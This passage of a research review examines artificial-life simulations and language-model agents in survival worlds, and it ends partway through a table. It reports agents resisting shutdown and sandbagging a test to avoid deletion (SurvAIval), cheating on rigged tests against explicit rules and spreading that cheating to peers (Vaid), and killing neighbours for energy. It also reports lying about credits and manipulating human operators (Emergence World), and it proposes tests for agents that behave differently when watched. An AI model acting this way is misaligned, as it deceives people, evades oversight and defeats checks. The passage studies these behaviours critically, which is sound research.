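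Lu and colleagues report that farming, tool use and communication evolved within 65,536 time steps in a simulation with 128 agents and 32 robots. They identified farming from maps of the terrain, which showed diagonal stripes of productive land forming. Agents traveled along the stripes and energy use rose sharply, but later the stripes collapsed and energy use fell. They inferred tool use because the robots moved along the same stripes during the same period and fertilized the land more. To measure communication, they calculated how much an agent's actions would change if the messages it received changed slightly. This sensitivity grew over time.

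Farming is the best supported of the three because the land itself changed. The robots evidently helped, but any message that reaches a robot reprograms it, so the agents may have accidentally programmed the robots to fertilize. Communication has the weakest support. An agent can be sensitive to messages that carry no useful information, and random changes to the networks might increase sensitivity without any benefit. The Lausanne researchers addressed this by evolving robots with disabled lights. Lu and colleagues suggest disabling communication as future work.

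Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, used a control that would suit JaxLife. Agents could release a long-lasting chemical into the cells around them. In ten runs the release worked normally, and in ten sham runs the agents used the energy but no chemical appeared. The complexity of the agents' actions was the same in both, so the agents were altering their environment without responding to the change. The equivalent in JaxLife would be to make agents spend energy on messages that never arrive.

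Lu and colleagues also increased the number of agents from 32 to 256 to test the effect of more computing power. No meaningful patterns formed with few agents, but large structures such as the stripes appeared as the number grew. Other measures did not rise steadily. Energy use was similar in all the smaller populations, while 256 agents went through booms and crashes as they exhausted their main food source. Sensitivity to messages stayed near zero at 256 agents, perhaps because messages from so many senders were mostly noise. The researchers warn that results vary wildly with the starting conditions, and they don't say in how many runs farming evolved.

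### The Harvard worlds

The Harvard team's simulator is more flexible than its experiments required. *DIRT* (Wang, Van Amburg and colleagues) describes weather, seasons, smells and sounds that a researcher can switch on or off. Harvard's account of the work, *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), includes a picture of the largest map, 1,024 × 1,024 cells, with 10,000 agents. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with larger populations, of more than 60,000 agents.

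The agents need water, energy and biomass, the material their bodies are made of. The total biomass never changes. An agent needs surplus biomass to reproduce, and its biomass stays where it dies. Energy slowly grows on loose biomass. Their neural networks have roughly 10,000 to 25,000 connections and no memory.

Bejjani and colleagues compared agents with and without a compass in a world called Beach, which has sea on one side and land on the other. Agents without a compass usually died if they wandered onto land, because they couldn't find their way back. In one run on a 256 × 256 map, these deaths nearly doubled the biomass on land within 50,000 steps. The sea could then support fewer and fewer agents, and the last one died at about 185,000 steps. In a comparable run with compasses, some agents began walking inland to eat the biomass and returning to drink. They had cleared the beach by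 200,000 steps, and the population stayed largely stable until the run ended at two million steps.

The researchers call this behavior "mining" and count it as present when loose biomass on land falls at least 10% below its peak. They ran each condition four times.

| Map width in cells | With compass: mined | With compass: died out | Without: mined | Without: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
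| 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Four runs are few, so they added a comparison of 192 runs at two sizes. Populations on the 512-cell map started mining at about six times the rate of those on the 128-cell map, and died out at about a twenty-fifth of the rate. A compass raised the rate of mining about 35-fold. (One sentence in the paper has mining starting sooner in smaller worlds, but these estimates point the other way.)

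It is less certain why size matters. Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones. They compared four large worlds with 64 small ones of the same total area, found mining much more reliable in the large worlds, and concluded that size changes the dynamics. But even if size changed nothing else, a group of small worlds joined side by side would outlast a single one, because the group dies out only when every part does. If each of 16 independent parts had a 30% chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all would be about four in a billion.

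In a more informative experiment, they kept the map at 256 × 256 and raised the share of cells that start with biomass from one in 16 to one in two. Peak populations rose from about 1,600 to 5,400, mining became more consistent, and extinction became rarer. Larger populations therefore seem to help even when distances stay the same. The initial number of agents made no significant difference, because populations of every starting size soon converged on the number the map could support.

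The miners may simply be walking in a fixed compass direction when they appear to be seeking water. Mining evolved in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads to water. It evolved in only two of four runs around a lake and three of four around a channel, where no single direction always does. A researcher could test this by putting a miner on a mirror-image beach. If it walked away from the sea when it ran low on water, a compass direction would predict its behavior better than the goal of reaching water. DIRT includes a tool for such tests, which places individual agents in a small, controlled world.

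In another world, which was all ocean, the team compared blind agents with agents that could see a 7 × 7 patch of cells. On the 512-cell map, sighted populations averaged 16,345 agents and blind ones 7,323. The sighted agents spent more time eating and less time moving. They attacked a third as often but killed about twice as many agents per attack (0.75 against 0.38).

Bejjani and colleagues interpret the accurate attacks as specialized predation. Kills per attack is a poor measure of skill, though, because one attack kills every agent in a 3 × 3 square. Some blind populations on smaller maps averaged more than one kill per attack, probably because blind agents gathered in dense clusters. Sighted agents almost never clustered, so their accuracy is better evidence that they aimed. To establish that they killed for food, the researchers would still need to count how often a killer moved onto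 its victim's cell and ate.

Repeating a run with the same random seed does not reliably give the same result, because the graphics processor can add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences grow over many steps. In Avida, Lenski and colleagues could undo one mutation and see what changed. In a world like Beach, a researcher would have to run the world many times with and without the mutation, because two runs could diverge through rounding alone.

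### Testing for open-endedness

Once the miners had cleared the beach, little changed for the remaining 1.8 million steps. A world can produce behavior that nobody specified and still settle into a stable state, so researchers need to test for open-endedness separately from unspecified behavior.

The activity measure that Bedau and colleagues used to track genotypes also applies to other components of a population, such as genes or species. Channon, in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, turns it into a series of steps. ("Tokyo Type 1" is a label for the continuing appearance of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions.) Step 1 is a quick check that total activity keeps rising. Step 2 removes persistence that is due to luck, using a "shadow" population without selection, like the neutral runs of Bedau and colleagues. The researcher regularly resets the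 shadow to match the real population, because otherwise the two would drift apart and the comparison would mean little. The adaptive activity of a component $i$ that is present at time $t$ is

$$a_i^N(t)=\sum_{\tau=0}^{t}\bigl[R_i(\tau)-S_i(\tau)\bigr],$$

where $R_i$ is 1 whenever the component exists in the real population and $S_i$ is 1 whenever it exists in the shadow. A gene that has existed for 1,000 steps in the real population and 900 in the shadow scores 100.

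A system passes step 3 if the total and the median of these scores keep rising and new components keep becoming significant. A component is significant only if its score exceeds the absolute value of the most negative score. For example, if the lowest score is −500, a new component needs a score above 500.

Geb, Channon's own system, also has agents with neural networks. It is the only self-contained artificial system that Channon lists as having passed step 3. Geb first passed an earlier version of the test. Channon (2006) then criticized that version, mainly for how it corrected for luck, and Geb passed the revised version too. But the complexity of Geb's agents grows only with the logarithm of the limits on population and network size. Channon estimates that even a population of 6.4 quadrillion would produce agents with at most about 53 active genes, while a nematode worm has about 20,000.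 It is also hard to see what Geb's agents are doing after the early stages, which would be a serious drawback in a testbed.

de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied the first three steps to a world in which agents eat one another and split into species. Agents inherit traits such as speed, lifespan and the energy they give each offspring, along with sensors that determine which other agents they can detect as prey. A sensor set to a speed of 10, for example, detects agents with speeds from 5 to 15. The researchers treated each value of a trait, such as a speed of 3, as a gene, and ran the world 20 times for two million steps.

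Total activity kept rising in eight runs, leveled off in four and was unclear in eight, which is what "partly passes" means here. All 20 runs failed after the shadow was subtracted. Total and median scores fell below zero, and new activity was almost always zero. These failures are probably connected, since very negative scores raise the threshold that a new gene has to exceed.

Using genes as the components may also have put the simulation at a disadvantage, because a new species that combines a familiar speed with a familiar lifespan contributes no new gene. de Pinho and Sinapayen therefore suggest repeating the test with individuals or species as the components. They also judged the curves by eye, which is a weak basis for the eight unclear cases. Packard and colleagues raise the more general problem that such statistics cover only the kinds of entity someone specified in advance. *Evolved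 Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) adds that these statistics don't distinguish innovations that build on earlier ones from those that don't.

Hughes and colleagues avoid choosing components by asking how well an observer can predict the system. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting what the system produces at time $T$ from its history up to $t$. Novelty means that for any $t$ and later $T$ there is a still later $T'$ with

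$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

and learnability means that for any $t<t'<T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Someone who tried to predict the population and biomass in the Beach world would probably find little novelty after the first 200,000 steps.

Pure chance can satisfy both conditions, however. Suppose a trait's value takes a random step of variance $\sigma^2$ in each generation, with no selection and no limit. The best prediction is its latest known value, and the expected squared error is $(T-t)\sigma^2$. This error grows as the observer predicts further ahead and shrinks as the observer sees more of the history, so the drifting trait counts as open-ended. Channon's test uses a shadow population to cancel such drift. Hughes and colleagues could reply that an observer who finds the trait uninteresting would not try to predict it, since they let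 the observer choose what is worth predicting. But then whether a system counts as open-ended depends heavily on that choice.

Genesis also did not achieve open-endedness. After Sharma removed the score, evolution stayed active in seven of 12 runs (95% confidence interval 30% to 83%), but the complexity of the agents leveled off in all seven. The software also intervened in the runs, adjusting the harshness of the conditions to keep 70 to 90% of the population viable and bringing back archived genomes when novelty fell. When Sharma removed either mechanism, more than 90% of runs failed.

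### Adding a task or an overseer

The Harvard agents evolved to cross dangerous ground for food and to kill their neighbors, although no score rewarded either behavior. Like the glider's passage through a ring of obstacles, these behaviors can be called misaligned only relative to a stated intention, and the researchers had assigned the agents no task.

A researcher could add a task to the Beach world by giving agents energy for carrying biomass to a depot. Agents would still need food and water, so the task would sometimes conflict with survival. By moving the depot farther from the sea, the researcher could measure how much risk agents accept before they stop delivering. The researcher could also measure specification gaming, such as agents taking biomass out of the depot and delivering it again. Stopping the energy reward would test whether agents that evolved with it keep delivering anyway.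 They might, because their networks don't change during life, but the habit would then fade over the generations if it reduced their number of offspring.

Adding an inspector would make it possible to measure whether agents behave differently when watched. Suppose part of the beach is off limits, a raid on it gains an agent 5 units of energy, and an inspector that catches the agent takes away 50. Raiding then gains energy on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 10%. If the inspector is visible, sighted agents might evolve to raid only when it is out of view. Comparing raiding rates with the inspector in view and out of view would measure this directly, whereas Ofria discovered a similar difference in Avida by accident. Separate runs could use, from the start, a sham inspector that looks the same but never punishes anyone. These runs would show whether the penalties cause the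 difference or the agents merely react to an object in their way.

The definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues also suggests a way to check the overseer. If the overseer's predictions of the agents' behavior stop improving as it sees more of their history, it is no longer learning from what it observes. Hughes and colleagues point out that a system humans can't understand well enough to oversee would also stop being open-ended for human observers, because it would no longer be learnable. In their view, how to steer an open-ended system toward an objective without ending its open-endedness is an unsolved problem.

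These additions would still not cover everything alignment researchers study. The Harvard agents have no memory and acquire a behavior only if selection favors it. Nobody can explain a task to them, so an agent that raids the forbidden ground was never told to stay away. Testing how agents treat an explicit restriction, such as the one a coding agent broke in the Darwin Gödel Machine, requires agents that can read instructions.

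## Language-model agents under scarcity and peer influence

The Harvard agents start with random networks and cannot read. A language-model agent (a language model run in a loop with memory and tools) can read a rule and break it. It also starts with what it learned from human text. This makes it a more realistic subject, but when it shows a behavior in the test world, it may already have learned that behavior from human text. A 2025 study of scarcity had this problem, and a 2026 study of cheating largely avoided it by controlling what each agent saw.

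### A grid with food, neighbors and a way to kill

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a 30 × 30 grid modeled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for sugar. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and a piece of food provides 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies, and one with 150 units can reproduce. Agents can also send messages, give energy to a neighbor, or kill a neighbor and take its energy. At each step the model receives a written description of its surroundings, writes out its reasoning, picks an action and writes a note to itself. The prompt contains the rules but no goal, not even staying alive.

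In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The two Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials. Killing gained the killer at most 20 units, enough to survive 20 more steps by standing still. But the agents saw only a small area, so they could not know that the rest of the grid was empty.

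Another experiment told a single agent to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time. When poison lay across the route and the prompt warned that an agent stepping on it would soon die, compliance fell from 100% to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while three other models still complied every time. Masumori and Ikegami describe the attacks as evidence of "genuine survival instincts" and suggest that the models absorbed these instincts from human writing.

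### Six trials per condition

Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they ran, but it was almost certainly six per condition. All their percentages are multiples of one sixth, which would fit 6 trials but also 12 or 18. The means and standard deviations point to 6. Claude Sonnet 4 shared energy in 16.7% of trials, with a mean of 0.333 gifts per trial and a standard deviation of 0.816. If one trial out of $n$ had $x$ gifts and the others had none, the mean is $x/n$ and the standard deviation is $x/\sqrt n$, so the standard deviation divided by the mean is $\sqrt n$. Here that ratio is 2.45, which is $\sqrt6$. Two other models' results under a different prompt give the same ratio. The table converts the percentages into numbers of trials out of six.

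| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Complied, safe route | Complied, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

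The "game" column comes from adding one sentence to the prompt, "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attacks fell from 83% to 17%, which sounds dramatic but means five trials against one. Fisher's exact test measures how often chance alone would divide six attacks at least this unevenly between two sets of six trials:

$$p=2\cdot\frac{\binom65\binom61+\binom66\binom60}{\binom{12}{6}}=\frac{74}{924}\approx0.08.$$

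This result misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, so it could be chance. Together, the three models that ever attacked did so in 11 of 18 trials without the sentence and 4 of 18 with it ($p \approx 0.04$). The sentence probably mattered, but the estimated size of its effect is unreliable.

The poison result has the same weakness for any single model. A fall in compliance from six of six trials to two of six has a $p$ of about 0.06. Across all eight models, though, compliance fell from 45 of 48 trials to 31 of 48, which is hard to attribute to chance. The poison fairly clearly deterred some agents, but it is much less clear which models differ from each other.

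### Does "stay alive" predict what the agents do?

If the agents had a survival instinct, the goal of staying alive should predict their behavior in both experiments. It predicts GPT-4o's behavior reasonably well, since that model usually killed its neighbor and usually avoided the poison. It fails for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which killed in half the trials but walked into the poison every time, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which avoided the poison in four of six trials but gave away energy when it was starving. By the strict definition of goal-directedness, "survival instinct" is a poor description of most of these models.

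GPT-4o attacked less when its prompt called the situation a game, but this does not settle the matter either, because two explanations predict it. Masumori and Ikegami take the restraint as a sign that the model's attacks were otherwise in earnest. That is possible, since a being that cares about its life has nothing to fear in a game. But a model that merely continues the kind of story its prompt suggests would also attack less when told it was in a game.

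The standard prompt does suggest a story, since it tells agents that they can "attack and kill" others and will die without energy, and it asks for their thoughts and feelings. Masumori and Ikegami tried milder words for attacking in preliminary runs and saw similar behavior, but they don't report a version without death, in which an agent with no energy would stop taking turns.

Agents that turned back from the poison might also have been trying to complete the task rather than to survive, since a dead agent can't collect treasure. Models that complied in every trial advanced about 6.7 cells on average, compared with 13 to 14 on the safe route to the same treasure, so their agents apparently died on the way. A better test would use a poison that kills only after the agent has delivered the treasure, so that refusing would protect the agent but wouldn't help it complete the task.

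Researchers have also found large effects of wording in other settings. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) kept the payoffs of a repeated game fixed and changed only how the instructions described it, and the models' level of cooperation changed significantly. The direction of such effects is hard to predict. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding numerical payoffs made a scenario look more like a formal game and pushed models toward self-interest, whereas the word "game" seems to have made GPT-4o gentler.

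Models also differ in which wording affects them. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose suppliers for a company under a rule that required certified ones, which cost nearly twice as much. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed when the prompt only stated the requirement, but obeyed 34% of the time when the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400. GPT-OSS-120B always obeyed in both cases.

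The prompt is as much a part of a language-model agent's environment as the food is, so a researcher who reports results for only one wording has sampled only one environment.

### Evolved behavior and behavior learned from text

Selection could not have produced the attacks on this grid. Offspring run the same model with the same weights as their parents, so there are no inherited differences between them. In the two-agent test, neither agent had enough resources to reproduce. The tendency to attack must have come from the models' earlier training and been brought out by the prompt.

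In contrast, *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a world in which a controller with only 20 adjustable numbers steers a simulated bacterium. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly near food. When it expires, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the body. No score rewards finding food, but in three independent runs, the share of time spent near food rose from about 3% to between 68% and 86%. When Shkolnikov reversed the food sensors, a controller that could no longer evolve steered away from food, while populations that could still evolve adapted. In an earlier version of this world, a constant backward push exploited the setup by keeping the body close enough to the food without using any sensors.

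Here the starting controllers lacked the skill, so it must have developed in the world, and Shkolnikov could change the world to find out what the skill depended on. Researchers can't trace a behavior learned from text this way. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) calls a language model's training its "genetic memory", which fits in that both are inherited from before the experiment. But Lenski and colleagues could rerun evolution in Avida with one reward removed, while retraining GPT-4o on text without stories of people fighting over food would be expensive.

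If a population evolves to attack, the conditions in its world favored attacking, and other populations under those conditions may do the same. An attack by a language model on its first day in the world is instead evidence about that model and its prompt. That evidence may still matter a great deal, because companies deploy the same models elsewhere. To measure the world's effect, a researcher could let agents pass written advice to their offspring, who could revise it. The attack rate in the first generation would show the model's initial tendency to attack. Comparing later changes in that rate with those in runs where advice is shuffled between families would show the effect of selection.

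### Tests with other models

The eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the attack test on 2026 models. *You Only Align Once* (2026) put 100 language-model agents in a version of Sugarscape, but it studied trade and cooperation. Pasichnyk ran a similar survival world with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In two 60-turn games with 16 agents and the lowest cost of living, the agents attacked 76 and 85 times. Two games are a small sample, but they show that at least one Claude model sometimes attacks. Attacks in that world wound instead of killing outright, which may make agents more willing to choose them.

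Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, went further than Masumori and Ikegami by telling agents that survival was their main motivation. Agents used energy for every word they generated and could regain it by answering exam questions. The five small models, run with five random seeds, rarely sabotaged each other when they could. When the prompt asked them to maximize the energy of the whole group, they donated energy to revive others, sometimes giving up their own survival to do so. Pressure to survive therefore doesn't reliably lead to aggression, at least in small models.

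*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most informative test of self-preservation in recent models, uses office tasks rather than a grid. It gave 15 models tasks in which the right decision would shut down, replace, restrict or retrain the agent itself. Agents resisted in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also included pairs of scenarios that differed only in who would bear the consequences. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, and in 5% when it would not. The poison experiment lacked this kind of comparison, which supports the view that the agents have some concern for their own continuation.

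In another paired comparison, a coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held a clinic's only copy of its notes. Much of what looks like self-preservation in these models is therefore protection of a task or of other people. Zhang and colleagues attribute the agent's incentive to preserve itself to its objective rather than to a survival instinct.

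### Cheating in teams of coding agents

GPT-4o's attacks broke no rule, because nobody had told it not to attack. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies agents that are given explicit rules. The agents work on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expects a wrong answer, so every correct program fails it. Their instructions forbid them to tamper with the tests or write code that recognizes particular test inputs. An honest agent can submit correct code that fails, or stop and report the problem. Any agent that passes the faulty test has cheated, which makes misaligned behavior easy to identify.

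The study consists of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, a total that counts the same agent again in each round. Most, 16,129, ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid fixed the design, sample size and main comparisons of each experiment beforehand, but recorded them in the project's own repository rather than an outside registry.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

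Those two percentages come from live teams, where nobody controlled which agents saw a cheat. An agent saw one only if a teammate had produced it, and teammates worked on the same problem. If agents are more likely to cheat on some problems than others, teammates will tend to cheat on the same ones even if they never look at the record. The gap between 94% and 4% therefore can't by itself establish that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

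The causal evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw. Vaid took code a real agent had used to cheat, planted it in the record, and changed one feature at a time. Each version usually went to 84 fresh agents, six for each of the same 14 problems. Fresh sessions of one model start out alike, so a large difference between the groups must come from the record. The next table combines three of these experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna. Its columns differ in whether the prompt included a sentence stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests.

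| What the agent saw | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier work | 4 of 68 (6%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, unlabeled | 54 of 84 (64%) | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 68 of 84 (81%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

Seeing an example of cheating, without any sign of approval, raised cheating from 6% to 64%. This is strong evidence that exposure causes cheating, even allowing for small differences between the experiments. But the sentence about acceptance raised cheating to 44% even when agents saw no example of it. That sentence also explains why a third of the agents in the live teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. In this study, as in the BFF soup, the first case and the spread had different causes.

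Vaid compares the spread to people following a group's norms, but the planted records suggest a simpler mechanism for much of it. All 84 agents used the accepted cheat when Vaid presented it as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 used it when Vaid presented it as their own earlier attempt. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on a peer. The agents have a failing test, and the record contains code that passes it.

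Approval still affects how often agents copy a cheat. When the record noted that auditors had later withdrawn the approval, copying fell from 96% to 68%. When the cheat was unlabeled, a warning from an honest teammate in the team's chat cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. But 82% still cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted.

Agents carried the habit of cheating over to a second problem, which started with an empty record, only when they stayed in the same conversation. In that case, 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The models' weights never changed, so the influence came mostly from the text of the conversation.

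### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On one problem, when the honest planted agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, it reached only 12%.

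The 44% and 2% again compare agents by what their live neighbors did, so they have the same weakness as the 94% and 4%. The rise over time is better evidence, but the planted cheater can't account for all of it. In the first round, at most six of the 191 unplanted agents in a network (3%) could see the cheater's code, yet 11% cheated. In a follow-up, Vaid found that 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did after seeing an empty record. Seeing teammates fail can evidently prompt cheating without any example to copy. All 12 networks contained a planted cheater, so the missing control is a network without one, run for the same number of rounds.

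On a second problem, no other agent cheated in any of 3,055 submissions, although the planted agent did. Cheating can spread through a large network, but two problems are too few to estimate how often it would.

### How far the two studies can be trusted

Vaid's central result is much stronger than anything in the Sugarscape study. Vaid found that 81 of 84 agents cheated, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 99%, while the Sugarscape study's five attacks in six trials give an interval of about 36% to over 99%. Vaid also isolated the suspected causes by changing one feature of the record at a time, whereas the Sugarscape study changed little besides the game sentence and the poison. Vaid's agents broke a written rule, but calling an attack in the Sugarscape study misaligned requires guessing what the designers wanted.

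The effect varied by model. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) informally ran two other Claude models 200 times on a small project. Some runs began with an approved cheat already in the code, and neither model copied it.

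Claude models can still pick up cheating from other agents. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed models code written by agents that had learned to manipulate the testing software during training. Claude Opus 4.7 adopted the trick often and GPT-5.5 almost never, roughly the reverse of Vaid's ranking. Both studies found that cheating passes between agents, but a model's resistance to one kind of cheating is poor evidence of its resistance to another.

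Vaid's problems are also unusual because an agent must cheat to pass. Few real tasks are like this, although very hard ones may come close. *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 agents working together on 71 mathematical conjectures. Nobody planted the cheating, which began once the agents reached harder open problems. The study covers only one swarm and lacks the controls needed to identify a cause, but it is closer to how people use such agents than an experiment with a planted record is.

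The Sugarscape tests would be easy to strengthen. The two agents start with so little energy that a trial takes only a few dozen model calls, far fewer than the persistent societies of Emergence World and *OpenLife* (2026) require. Researchers could run 84 trials per condition on current models and include separate versions that remove the word "die", add a rule against attacking, or let one agent see that another has attacked and survived.

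## Emergence World and OpenLife: persistent agents connected to the real world

The agents in the Sugarscape study and in Vaid's coding teams worked in closed worlds, where everything they read came from the experimenter or from each other. Two projects from 2026 kept language-model agents running for weeks and connected them to the real world. Emergence World is a simulated town whose residents can look up current news. OpenLife puts its agents directly on the ordinary internet, where strangers can email them and buy things from them.

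### A town with needs, tools and votes

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town with more than 40 places, including a library, a town hall and a police station. The town keeps New York time and has New York's current weather. Ten agents live there, each with a role such as explorer or conflict mediator. At every turn, the software writes a prompt that lists the agent's role, needs, memories and relationships, and the model responds by calling tools.

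Agents have more than 120 tools. About 30 are always available, for moving, planning and sending messages. Another 40 or so appear when the agent's recent reasoning makes them relevant, and up to 50 are available only in certain circumstances. For example, an agent can vote only at the town hall, and the software blocks any attempt to vote elsewhere, whatever the agent writes.

Each agent's memory consists of a searchable, dated record of events, a diary, and a label for its relationship with each of the other agents, so a grudge can last beyond the conversation that started it.

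Each agent's energy runs down constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on grants. It can also receive credits as a gift or steal them. Agents can propose to change the town's constitution, add a tool, create an agent or permanently remove one. A proposal passes if 70% of the agents support it, and a hidden administrator, itself a language model, carries it out.

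### Five populations and their crimes

Akkil and colleagues compared five copies of the town over 15 days. In each of four copies, all ten agents ran on the same model. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The crime totals include only successful punches, thefts and acts of arson, not failed attempts, threats or lies. The survivor figures in the table come from the paper, and the crime totals come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a web article by Emergence AI, the company that built the town.

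| Population | Survivors out of 10 | Recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |

The crime totals are hard to compare because the populations lasted different lengths of time. The Grok and Gemini towns both had about 4.6 crimes a day for each of their ten original agents, yet every Grok agent died and every Gemini agent survived. Crime alone therefore can't explain the extinction, and Akkil and colleagues don't break the deaths down by cause. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes partly because they did little of anything, including what they needed to do to stay alive.

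The Claude agents committed no crimes but told the most confirmed lies. Typically, an agent told one neighbor after another that it had no credits and was about to shut down, when the town's ledger showed that it still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 lies in the Claude town, seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. Each message counts separately, so a plea sent to five neighbors counts as five lies. The 29 messages flagged as deceptive in the Claude town, including 11 from experiments that the agents had declared, came from about six episodes.

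The ledger was essential here. A language model searched the logs for deception and flagged 28 actions in the mixed town, but only 12 were confirmable lies. Some of the others were truthful complaints about thefts and fires. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the researchers could confirm only two completed deals across all five towns.

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' view that the agents turned to crime because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities. The Grok town's log doesn't fit this explanation, since one agent punched another within hours of the start, the victim hit back at once, and five agents had broken rules by the end of the first day. The Claude agents' lies are better evidence for long tests, because the first flagged message came on the tenth day, after a one-week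 run would have ended.

### What the prompt invited

Akkil and colleagues forbade theft and violence but gave the agents tools for both, as the security company Malwarebytes points out. They did this on purpose, to create moral dilemmas, and a testbed needs such options. But the prompt also gave agents reasons to choose them. Besides energy, each agent has a need called influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, just before a warning that physical violence is criminal. According to its description, the arson tool is only for an agent whose character is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

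Some roles pushed agents in the same direction. The conflict mediator is told to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist is told to "take what you can". An agent called Mira had the role of running social experiments and influencing behavior, and every agent's prompt promised secrets to uncover in the town "and beyond". Emergence AI nonetheless presents it as a surprise that Mira began treating the human operators as experimental subjects and tested whether public posts could manipulate them.

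The rules were also less complete than the paper's summary of them. Akkil and colleagues write that explicit rules prohibited deception, hoarding, theft, violence and arson, but the prompt, constitution and tool descriptions they reproduce contain no rule against deception or hoarding. Elsewhere, they describe lying as breaking no explicit rule. So the Claude agents' false pleas were dishonest, but unlike the cheating by Vaid's agents, they did not violate an instruction.

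All five populations had the same roles and tools, so these invitations can't explain why Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes and Claude agents none. But they do affect what we can conclude about any one model from its crime count. A model that punches a neighbor after reading that punching restores its influence may not do so without that sentence. As with the word "game" in the Sugarscape study, testing a second version of the prompt would show how much the wording affects behavior.

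### Did mixed company change the agents?

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's safety depends partly on the surrounding population, because agents adopt the norms of those around them. They call this normative drift. As evidence, they compare how often each model broke the rules in its own town and in the mixed one.

| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
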